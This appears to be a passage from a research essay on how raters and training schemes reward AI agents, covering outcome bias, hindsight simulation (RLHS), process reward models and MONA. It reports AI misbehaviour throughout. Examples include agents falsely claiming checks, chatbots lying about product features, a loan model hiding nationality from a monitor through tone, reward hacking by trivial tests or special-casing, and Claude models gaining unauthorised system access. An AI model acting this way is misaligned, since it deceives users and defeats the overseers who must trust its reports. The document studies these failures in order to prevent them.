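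Alice always got what she needed in the experiment, so the options differed only in how good the manners were. The experiment therefore can't show that a display of good intent outweighs a good result. In RLHF, raters often face similar choices between two acceptable answers, and displays of good intent could decide many of those.

Every conversation also included an apology, so the study doesn't show whether apologizing helps. Older experiments had mixed results. In *When Robot (Vs. Human) Employees Say “Sorry” Following Service Failure*, travellers who read about a mistake were more willing to return if a human employee apologized than if nobody did, but a robot's apology made no such difference. A second study found that robots' apologies made older travellers more satisfied. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of 37 people, found that AI agents seemed more intelligent and likeable when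 they accepted blame and apologized sincerely than when they blamed others. Apologizing may therefore be better than blaming others, even if it is no better than saying nothing.

A friendly manner can apparently protect an AI's reputation even when people know that something went wrong. In Mou, Ye and Ma's *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), participants made seven rounds of risky investment decisions with a chatbot that acted like either a friend or a servant. They trusted the friendly chatbot more, and their trust fell less after they experienced its failures. But a friendly role involves more than stated good intentions, and the experiment didn't compare a friendly chatbot that failed with an unfriendly one that succeeded.

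### When a display is an honest signal

Training raters to ignore displays altogether would be a mistake. Agent A's message is true, and a rater without the log would lose useful information by ignoring it. A display is informative when careful agents produce it more often than careless ones, and training will preserve that difference only if it doesn't reward faking the display.

One way to achieve this is to make the display hard to fake. If claiming a check raises approval by 30 points, the effort and risk of making the claim should outweigh that gain for a careless agent but not for a careful one. Either agent can say how much it cares with no effort, so developers could require the message to include file sizes and *checksums* (short codes calculated from a file's contents) from the backup. Agent A could collect these while checking. Agent C would have to open the backup to get them,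 which is most of the work it was trying to avoid, or invent them and risk being caught by a simple comparison with the real ones.

People seem to use sacrifices in this way when they judge each other. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people thought apologies were more sincere when the apologizer gave up more to make them. The paper's own study, which had no human raters, tested whether AI models' apologies predict what the models do next. Each model played against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told the players how the last round had ended. The players then decided whether to apologize, saw each other's messages, and made their next move. The table shows what happened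 after both had supposedly defected.

| Model | Cooperated after apologizing | Cooperated without apologizing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Almost always apologized |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Almost always apologized |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |

An apology predicted better outcomes in Claude's games but worse ones in Mistral's. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always kept the implied promise, but they also nearly always apologized, so their apologies didn't help separate better runs from worse ones. Stated reasons were no more reliable across models. When players apologized for a one-sided defection and said they wanted to repair trust, about 74% of Claude's games went on to mutual cooperation, while about 49% of Mistral's ended with both players defecting.

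The models chose when to apologize, so these figures don't show that apologizing *caused* anyone to cooperate. That doesn't matter much to a rater, who only needs to know whether an apology predicts good behaviour. But the rater would need a separate record for each model, updated as training changed the model.

In another version of the game, players could attach compensation to an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty. After a one-sided defection, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral didn't. The Claude and Mistral results may not show that costly apologies can be unreliable too. The game ended after the next move and the compensation didn't affect any later score, so the models may have given up nothing that mattered to their choices.

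Records of an agent's past behaviour can make its displays more honest and easier to interpret. In Lang and colleagues' model, an ideally rational rater who knows exactly how an agent tends to behave isn't misled on average by what it shows. Real raters could come closer to that ideal if they saw an agent's history alongside its message, such as "this agent claimed a check in 50 audited runs, and the check appears in the log for 31 of them." Raters who see anonymous answers one at a time can't learn which agents to believe.

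Developers could also subtract $F$ points whenever an agent claims to have checked and the files later turn out to be lost. Honest checking then earns $0.8 - 0.01F$ on average, and a false claim earns $0.9 - 0.2F$. Honest checking scores higher once $F$ exceeds about 0.53, and nobody has to read a log. Agent A will sometimes be penalized for bad luck, but at that level it loses only about 0.005 points per run on average. If half of the losses never came to light, the penalty would have to be twice as large. It would also have to arrive in time to affect training. A user may not open the old folder for months, so the developer would need to delay the rating or simulate the consequences.

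## Rating before or after the consequences are known

Developers can penalize an agent for losing files only if somebody discovers the loss before the rating is final. Research on outcome bias suggests that raters shouldn't know the result, because a bad one can lower their rating of a sound decision. Research on RLHF suggests that they should, because raters who don't know the result have to predict it, and an AI can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

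*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to solve the second problem. Its method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows raters a simulated result before asking for their feedback. Language models served as the raters during training, but 200 people then tried two of the finished chatbots.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of features and the customer can't. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation when it ends, before the television arrives. That rating depends on what Liang and colleagues call the *foresight value*:

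$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, including which televisions really have 8K. $U(s)$ is how well things can be expected to go for the customer in that state, given what the customer does next. The average is over $b$, the rater's beliefs about the state after the conversation. The *hindsight value* uses different beliefs:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

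These beliefs, $w$, belong to a *world model*, a system that predicts what would happen next. (Despite the name, hindsight value has nothing to do with hindsight bias.)

The chatbot's words can change $b$. If it writes that the cheapest television has 8K, the customer expects to be happy with it and gives a high rating, whether or not the claim is true. Training then reinforces the claim. As long as the developers leave the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot's words can't change $w$. They then affect the hindsight value only through what the customer buys, so the chatbot raises that value by giving advice that leads to better purchases.

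A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and the world model then works out whether the purchase has the features the customer wanted. The rater sees the conversation and this result for each of two shops, then picks the shop that gave better service. The rest of the training works as usual. Any mistakes the world model makes don't encourage the chatbot to manipulate the customer, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

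Independence is harder to get in the backup example. A simulator given only Agent C's message would predict a 1% risk of loss and repeat the rater's mistake, so it needs the log. A developer who has only the agent's message can't simulate the consequences properly and has to wait to see what happens.

### Happier customers and worse purchases

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot had information on the price and eight features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting. One language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the rater and, in the main experiments, the world model.

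Each purchase decision received a score from −1 to 1. Buying an option without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying an option with the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, and a third, whose resolution wasn't specified, cost $1,010. Buying the $1,438 set would score 1, and buying the $1,860 set would score 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer chose it.

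The table gives results for the shopping chatbot, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the rater gave feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As ordinary RLHF went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Only a purchase without the required feature can score below 0, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked it. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested chatbots that Liang and colleagues had trained with RLHF and reports that the training made them more indifferent to the truth, which is a better description than saying they planned to deceive.

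The last row supports the argument about independence. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but training on its simulations still produced much better advice than training on immediate ratings.

A language model's ratings may not resemble a person's. Liang and colleagues checked ten of their training scenarios with 30 people each, and the simulated rater's choice matched the majority every time. This is encouraging but imprecise, because ten matches out of ten would still happen about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. Majority votes also don't show how much the people disagreed.

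### Two hundred real customers

In the human study, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated result. They asked it about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return it.

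| | Chatbot trained on ratings before the result | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

These people were judging real AI output, and they rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result. A company choosing by immediate satisfaction would have had no good reason to avoid the chatbot that left most of its customers with regrets. For that chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

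The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 isn't outcome bias. The customers hadn't seen the table of features, so when they learned that a television lacked 8K, they also learned that the chatbot had misled them. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the result was evidence about information that only the chatbot had when it gave the advice.

The study also doesn't show that raters who know the results will treat good decisions fairly. Luck played little part in the shop, since a television either had the feature or didn't. Raters there never had to judge sound advice that ended badly, which is the difficulty with both the surgeon whose patient died and Agent A.

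### The backup example with known results

In the earlier calculation, raters saw only messages, and a false claim to have checked earned more than honest checking. Suppose they now learn whether the files survived, and that 30% of claims to have checked are false. After a loss, the probability that the claim was false is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.20}{0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 90\%$$

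After a success it is about 26%, only slightly lower than before. A loss is informative again when the agent's account may be untrue, as Baron and Hershey's caveat about deceptive decision makers implies.

Suppose the raters respond by giving no approval after any loss, and otherwise approve as before.

| What the agent does | Reward if raters don't know the result | Reward if a loss earns nothing |
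|---|---|---|
| Checks and says so | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.99 − 0.10 ≈ 0.79 |
| Falsely claims a check | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Doesn't check or claim to | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |

Honest checking now gets the highest reward. Under the light training described earlier, false claims would fall from 5% of runs to about 2% instead of rising to 38%, and the risk of losing data would fall to 1.4%.

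A rater who had the log would be wrong to use this rule, because it penalizes Agent A for bad luck. But the average penalty is only 0.009 points per run for Agent A, compared with 0.18 for Agent C.

This reversal depends on the numbers. Checking lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and avoiding a loss raises it by 0.9, so checking is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of a loss by more than about 11 percentage points. If careless deletion instead lost data 2% of the time and careful deletion 0.1%, lying would still earn more reward even if raters gave nothing after a loss. Raters would have to take off more than 5 points for each loss to change that. Most of the harms people worry about have a risk below 20%, so this will often be the case.

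### Luck and repeated simulation

Even when honesty scores higher on average, a developer needs many real results to detect the difference. Honest checking averages 0.07 points more per run than a false claim, but each run ends in either approval or no approval, so it would take about 240 runs of each kind before the gap was twice its standard error.

A simulator can run the same decision many times. If a single result has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $N$ independent results has standard deviation

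$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the returns used earlier, losing the files subtracts 10 and checking subtracts 0.1. One run by Agent C returns either 0 or −10. Over 100 simulated runs, its average would be around −2, give or take 0.4, and Agent A's would be around −0.2, give or take 0.1. A rater comparing those averages would almost never prefer Agent C. With enough runs, luck averages out, and rating an agent by its average result becomes the same as rating the quality of its decision. In real use, the folder is deleted only once, so the rater sees a single outcome that still depends on luck.

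The simulator should start from what the agent could have known and vary the hidden state of the backup from run to run. If it copied the real disk instead, and the backup on that disk happened to be damaged, all 100 runs would lose the files and Agent A would look very bad.

Liang and colleagues' method samples outcomes repeatedly during training. It might be better to show raters an average, or a count such as "1 of 100 runs lost the files", than one simulated result per comparison. As the lottery example showed, choices between single results are weak evidence of whether a gamble is worth taking.

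Simulators can also isolate the effect of one decision by holding everything else fixed. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents a simulated food wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. Customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks, so a bad decision can look harmless for some time. The researchers can restart the business from any saved morning, change one decision, and compare the final profits.

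No raters took part, but the results show that a rater can learn little from a model's sensible note about what the model will do next. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Bansal and colleagues also replayed some of the episodes in which a model's notes had called for restocking but it had not placed the orders. Placing them raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

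They also trained an open model, partly by having it continue from saved mornings. On a business it hadn't seen, it reversed its commitments to protect customers from short deliveries 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the share of quarters losing over $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be chance, and it was hard even in a simulator to show that better behaviour led to better results.

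### Harms that raters don't see in time

Real users sometimes rate a conversation before acting on it and sometimes after. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to study over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by supplying a complete script for a difficult message to a partner.

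Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on the AI's words in a way that didn't fit their values. These users often expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". When users had instead come to believe something false, the share stayed above average, apparently because they hadn't noticed.

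This is some of the best evidence on the question, because the raters were real users judging real AI output for their own reasons. But it is only a correlation, since different people had different conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated another answer. The result fits Liang and colleagues' account, but adds a limit that their shop example doesn't have. The shop's customer soon discovers that a television lacks 8K, whereas someone with a false belief may never learn that it is false and will keep giving high ratings.

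OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a public failure of this sort, an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company released it on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with regrets, but it would do less for the users in Sharma and colleagues' data who were still satisfied with their false beliefs.

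Some harms also develop too slowly to show in any one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. If sycophantic AI gradually makes dealing with other people feel like more effort, as the title states, someone rating the third conversation can't be expected to see that harm.

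Liang and colleagues' theory gives a rough idea of how far ahead raters need to look. Economists and computer scientists often *discount* the future, multiplying the value of each later step by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If raters see the next $N$ steps, up to $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible total value could come from steps they don't see. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, that share is 73% if raters see 30 days ahead and 2.5% if they see a year ahead. These are worst cases, since most consequences of most advice arrive early. The theory also assumes that raters weigh the results they see sensibly, but research on outcome bias gives reason to doubt this.

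Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer a mode trained on later outcomes, such as less regret and more progress towards a user's goals. They accept that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the delay grows, and that training then tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. In the backup example, if raters give no reward after a loss, they must learn of at least 58% of losses in time for honest checking to remain the higher-rated behaviour.

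### Mistakes by simulators and by raters

Simulating consequences avoids waiting for the real ones, but training can exploit a simulator's errors even when the AI's words can't cause those errors. If the simulator estimated the risk of an unchecked deletion at 5% instead of 20%, a false claim would get a reward of about 0.86 and honest checking 0.79. Honest checking would get the higher reward only if the simulator's estimate were above about 12%. Making the simulator independent of the AI's words therefore removes the incentive to mislead it, but leaves an incentive to take actions whose risk it underestimates.

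A simulator may also show raters too little. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer choosing among three dishwashers wanted the cheapest one with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with simulated results recommended a suitable one for $950 and didn't mention another suitable one for $770. In training, raters had learned only about the item the customer chose, so they had no reason to mark the chatbot down when the customer overpaid. The researchers also tried showing raters the facts about every option, but a developer can do that only when someone knows those facts.

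*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on whole conversations with simulated users against training on single replies in real conversations. Training with simulated users consistently did as well or better only when those users were sufficiently humanlike.

Even a realistic reaction can be a poor guide to the result. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learned on the job from simulated users. When the users knew it had failed, they sometimes gave up politely and thanked it warmly for its effort. The system that interpreted their reactions mistook some of these thanks for signs of success, so the model was rewarded for seeming to try even though it had failed. Three of the five runs collapsed on the first day and never recovered, because nearly everything the model learned came from failed attempts.

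Real results that are due to luck can also mislead AI judges. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 AI models the record of a task for which one tool was clearly more reliable than another. In the key condition, a previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson along with the full record and chose a tool. It chose the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

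Adding an instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the figure to 7.5%. An instruction that was the same after success and failure, and that allowed the rater to answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Most of the effect came from tasks whose record didn't state that failures were independent, where a recent failure might reasonably suggest a continuing fault. Five of the models showed little or no effect. Unlucky failures of the better tool had more influence than lucky successes of the worse tool, which had almost none.

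Replacing human raters with AI ones may not remove hindsight bias either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research in which language models judged clinical cases differently once they knew the outcome. Nakayashiki cites another study, on legal responsibility, in which the effect was much larger in language models than in people. Giving raters the count from 100 simulated runs might reduce the bias, because no single outcome would seem inevitable, but apparently nobody has tested this.

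### When the result should count

The two bodies of research disagree less than they seem to, because their judges knew different things. The students judging the bypass operation knew everything relevant that the surgeon knew, while the customers in the shop had to rely on what the chatbot told them. Raters should therefore learn the result when it could reveal something about the AI's conduct that they couldn't otherwise find out. They don't need it when they have a complete log and reliable odds for the possible outcomes.

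Many raters are somewhere in between, with a possibly incomplete log and a rough idea of the risk. Developers could ask them to rate twice, as the shoppers did. Raters would first score the decision from the log, without knowing the result, and could not change that score later. They would then learn the result and say only whether it gives any reason to think that the agent's report was false or that the risk was higher than anyone supposed.

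If the files are gone but the log clearly shows a proper check, Agent A keeps its first score. If the log has a gap where the check should be, the loss is a reason to audit the run. Rating this way would take longer than giving a single mark, so it probably makes sense only for jobs where a mistake would be serious.

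## When rewarding the process is justified

A rater who scores an agent's decision from the log, before learning the result, is supervising the process. Developers who train an AI this way rely on four premises:

1. Outcomes are too noisy, too late or too easy to game to serve as the reward.
2. Raters can judge steps better than they can judge results.
3. The steps that raters see are the steps that produced the action.
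4. Rewarding steps that raters approve of teaches an AI to take good steps, and not just steps that look good.

The evidence comes from people labelling real AI solutions to mathematics problems, from training experiments that mostly used automated graders, and from older research on people who were accountable to others.

### Where the idea came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, their 2022 post for the research organisation Ought. Their example was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work before seeing it work because its deployment plan and its parts were both well understood. They wanted people to be able to trust AI in the same way. Developers would break a long task into short ones that a person can understand, and supervise each of those.

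They gave two reasons for rewarding the process. First, for many important tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades, nobody can collect enough results to train on. Second, a capable system rewarded for results will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

Ought also foresaw why developers might not do this. They can nearly always improve a measured result by training the whole system on it, but the separate steps then stop meaning anything on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject such changes to itself. A reader objected that the people maintaining the system would have little reason to let it reject them while under pressure to improve results.

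*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems. In the most outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. In the simplest process-based method, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The table also shows results with a reward model. "Wrong reasoning" is the share of right answers that had at least one wrong step.

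| How the model was trained | Reward model chose the final solution | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | No | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | No | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Yes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions that an outcome reward model scored highest | Yes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then steps that a process reward model scored highest | Yes | 12.9% | 3.8% |

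The top two methods got about the same number of answers right, but the outcome-based one more often did so through bad reasoning. One solution with a correct final answer contains the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day", describing a man. The size of the difference is uncertain because human raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rate of wrong reasoning is 7.9% for the outcome-based method and 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

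The reward model in the fourth row learned only from final answers, but surprisingly its scores agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, and with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Bad steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics, but an agent that manipulates its users may get better ratings for it.

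Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A reward model trained on these labels picked the attempt it rated highest from many attempts at each test problem, and was right 78.2% of the time. On newer science and mathematics exams it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

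The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions labeled by the large process reward model. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. But in all these experiments, the reward models only chose between finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately didn't train the model that wrote them. The results therefore support the premise about judging steps, but they don't show what an AI learns when such judgments become its reward.

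### How a step gets its score

A process reward model reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Suppose an agent finds the backup, confirms that it opens, and deletes the folder, and the model gives these steps 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. The run's score is the product of the three, 0.92. If the middle step looks doubtful and gets 0.30, the product falls to 0.29, so one low step score can give the whole run a low score. The product also penalises length. A run of fifty steps at 0.99 scores 0.61, while a run of ten steps at 0.97 scores 0.74. Using the lowest step score instead would reverse that ranking, but Lightman and colleagues got their best results with the product.

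Developers can also reward each step as the AI takes it. In the last row of Uesato and colleagues' results, the model proposed 96 versions of each step, the reward model picked one, and the model continued from there. The model then trained on the resulting solutions.

Labels from people are expensive, so many developers estimate them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to let the model finish the task many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds:

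$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{\text{successful completions from step } t}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

With enough completions, deleting the folder after a check would score about 0.99 and deleting it without one about 0.80. This removes most of the luck, but it rates a step by its results, so a "process reward" may contain no judgment of the process. If an agent can game the final test, steps that set up the cheating will get high scores too. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers have to rely on such estimates for agents because it is harder than in mathematics to tell whether a single action is correct.

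Even when people supply the labels, checking a step is different from approving of its motive. The labellers in mathematics judged whether lines such as "So 5x = 6x - 14" were correct, not whether the model was trying to be helpful. Similarly, a rater can use the log to check whether an agent opened the backup, but not whether it cared about the user. The success of step labels in mathematics therefore supports rewarding correct steps, but doesn't support rewarding an AI for displaying good intentions.

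### When results are good enough

Some outcomes are quick and easy to measure reliably, which is an obvious objection to the first premise. A computer can check a formal proof, and a chip designer can measure power consumption and area. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback tends to suit tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback tends to suit other tasks. In their experiment, outcome feedback also took only one to four tokens of labelling per problem, instead of hundreds.

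One argument for rewarding the process is that models learn slowly from results, even reliable ones. Suppose a model gets a hard problem wrong 95% of the time. Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides about 0.3 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If an attempt fails and each of its ten steps is equally likely to contain the first mistake, learning which step it was adds about 3 bits. Lightman and colleagues think this extra information is why step labels worked so well. But the argument is about efficiency, which may not matter to a developer who can check millions of answers automatically.

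A better reply is that most of what agents do doesn't meet the "reliable and complete" condition. A test suite measures only whether a program passes the tests, and an agent may be able to influence those tests. The result of deleting the folder is hard to fake, but it arrives months late and depends partly on luck. So the premise holds for much agent work, though not for proofs.

### How well raters must judge steps

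In Rosset and colleagues' study, raters who watched a web-browsing agent agreed with each other less about its process than about its outcome. This counts against the second premise, although raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, everyone who watched the robot hand might have agreed that it was holding the ball when it wasn't.

Raters can also fail to recognise a good step. The 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match victory over the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, so a process rater would have marked it down, but it turned out to be brilliant. Uesato and colleagues accept that process supervision requires more human understanding, and suggest training raters or giving them AI assistance.

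But raters who read logs don't have to be very good to be more informative than results, because results are a weak signal. The table shows how many runs of a careful agent and a careless one a developer would need for the difference between them to be twice its standard error, assuming every loss is discovered.

| What the rating is based on | Careless agent marked down | Careful agent marked down | Runs of each needed |
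|---|---|---|---|
| Whether files were lost | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| A poor reader of the log | 60% | 30% | 20 |
| Whether files were lost, when losses are rarer | 2% | 0.1% | 228 |
| A very poor reader of the log | 55% | 45% | 198 |

When losses are rare, the judgment of a rater who is only slightly better than chance at spotting a missing check is about as useful as the results. So even mediocre process raters may be worth having when the risk is a rare disaster.

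This calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are random. If they all miss the same kind of fault, more ratings won't help, and training can reinforce that fault. Errors also build up over long runs. A rater who wrongly objects to 2% of good steps will object to at least one step in 64% of flawless 50-step runs.

Automated judges also have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually did badly on problems harder than those in the two standard collections.

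Lightman and colleagues also gave the mathematics labellers the correct final answer, which is help that raters of agents may lack. The labellers therefore knew whether a solution had ended correctly when they judged its steps. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, since a wrong answer proves that some step was wrong. But a lost folder doesn't prove that Agent A made a mistake, and raters who know about the loss may look for a fault that isn't there.

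### Whether the visible steps did the work

The third premise is safest for actions. If the log is complete, it shows the command that deleted the folder. The premise is much weaker for written reasoning, because the trace may not reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Raters who reward written steps may therefore increasingly be rewarding a partial account of the model's reasoning.

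Developers can try to make the written step matter by giving the next step nothing else to work from. A loan application experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

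After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were better than they could have been without information about nationality. It had learned to pass that information on through tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application said she was Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only that word to "English", the summary warned about her extremely low margin. Each summary would look reasonable to a rater who saw it alone. The rewritten application did determine the decision, but through its tone rather than the facts a reader would think mattered.

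### Steps that only look good

The loan model earned a separate reward for each step and still learned to cheat, so step-level rewards alone don't ensure that the fourth premise holds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* similarly objects that learned step judges bring back, one step at a time, the gaming that automatic checks of the final answer had removed. It proposes replacing the judge with a program wherever a program can check the step. That would work for checking whether a backup contains certain files, but hardly for judging whether a plan was sensible.

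Farquhar and colleagues suggest changing what a step's reward includes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that maximise the immediate reward plus everything it can expect later:

$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

An early step can therefore earn credit for making later steps easier to cheat on. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

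$$r_t + a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is how much the overseer expects the action to improve future prospects, judged without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

One test of this used a model that had to write test cases for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. An automated judge scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. This produced better programs than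 ordinary training did, despite a lower measured reward.

Something similar could happen with the backup. Suppose an agent writes a script to verify the backup, runs it, and may delete the folder only if the script reports success. Ordinary training would favour a script that nearly always reports success, perhaps by checking only that a backup folder exists. Under MONA, the reward for writing the script depends only on the overseer's judgement of the script.

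MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that looked up the expected answers. Agent C's false sentence also takes a single step, and if the overseer believes it, MONA will reward it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. In the disk case, that unit should include the log as well as the message.

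In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries because this improved those decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good, not on its consequences. This advice conflicts with the hindsight method that Liang and colleagues used for shopping chatbots, in which raters see simulated consequences before giving feedback.

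Both sides have a point, because they worry about different failures. A chatbot that lies about a television can fool a customer in one step, and showing raters how the purchase turned out exposes the lie. An agent that writes its own tests can corrupt the result raters later see. I expect hindsight to help when the agent can't influence how the result is measured, and foresight to be safer when it can.

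MONA also has a drawback. An agent trained this way would probably never learn AlphaGo's surprising move, because no overseer would have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback outweighed MONA's benefits for the systems of the time. That may have changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations.

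### Good actions with bad reasons

A small experiment from 2025 suggests that raters shouldn't ignore a model's reasons altogether, even if they should check its steps and not reward professed motives. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing a special case for the incorrect one. When told to pass the tests at any cost, it cheated 28% of the time.

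The researchers then threw away every solution that cheated, deleted the instruction from the 146 honest examples that remained, and trained the model on them. The model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest examples that kept the instruction reduced cheating.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so the model may have learned to think about passing tests without being told to. The researchers didn't train a model on the answers alone, which would have been the best check on this. Two other models, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training, but still more than after training on examples with the instruction left in. The researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat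 today. But the result shows that selecting for good outcomes can leave bad habits of thought in the training data.

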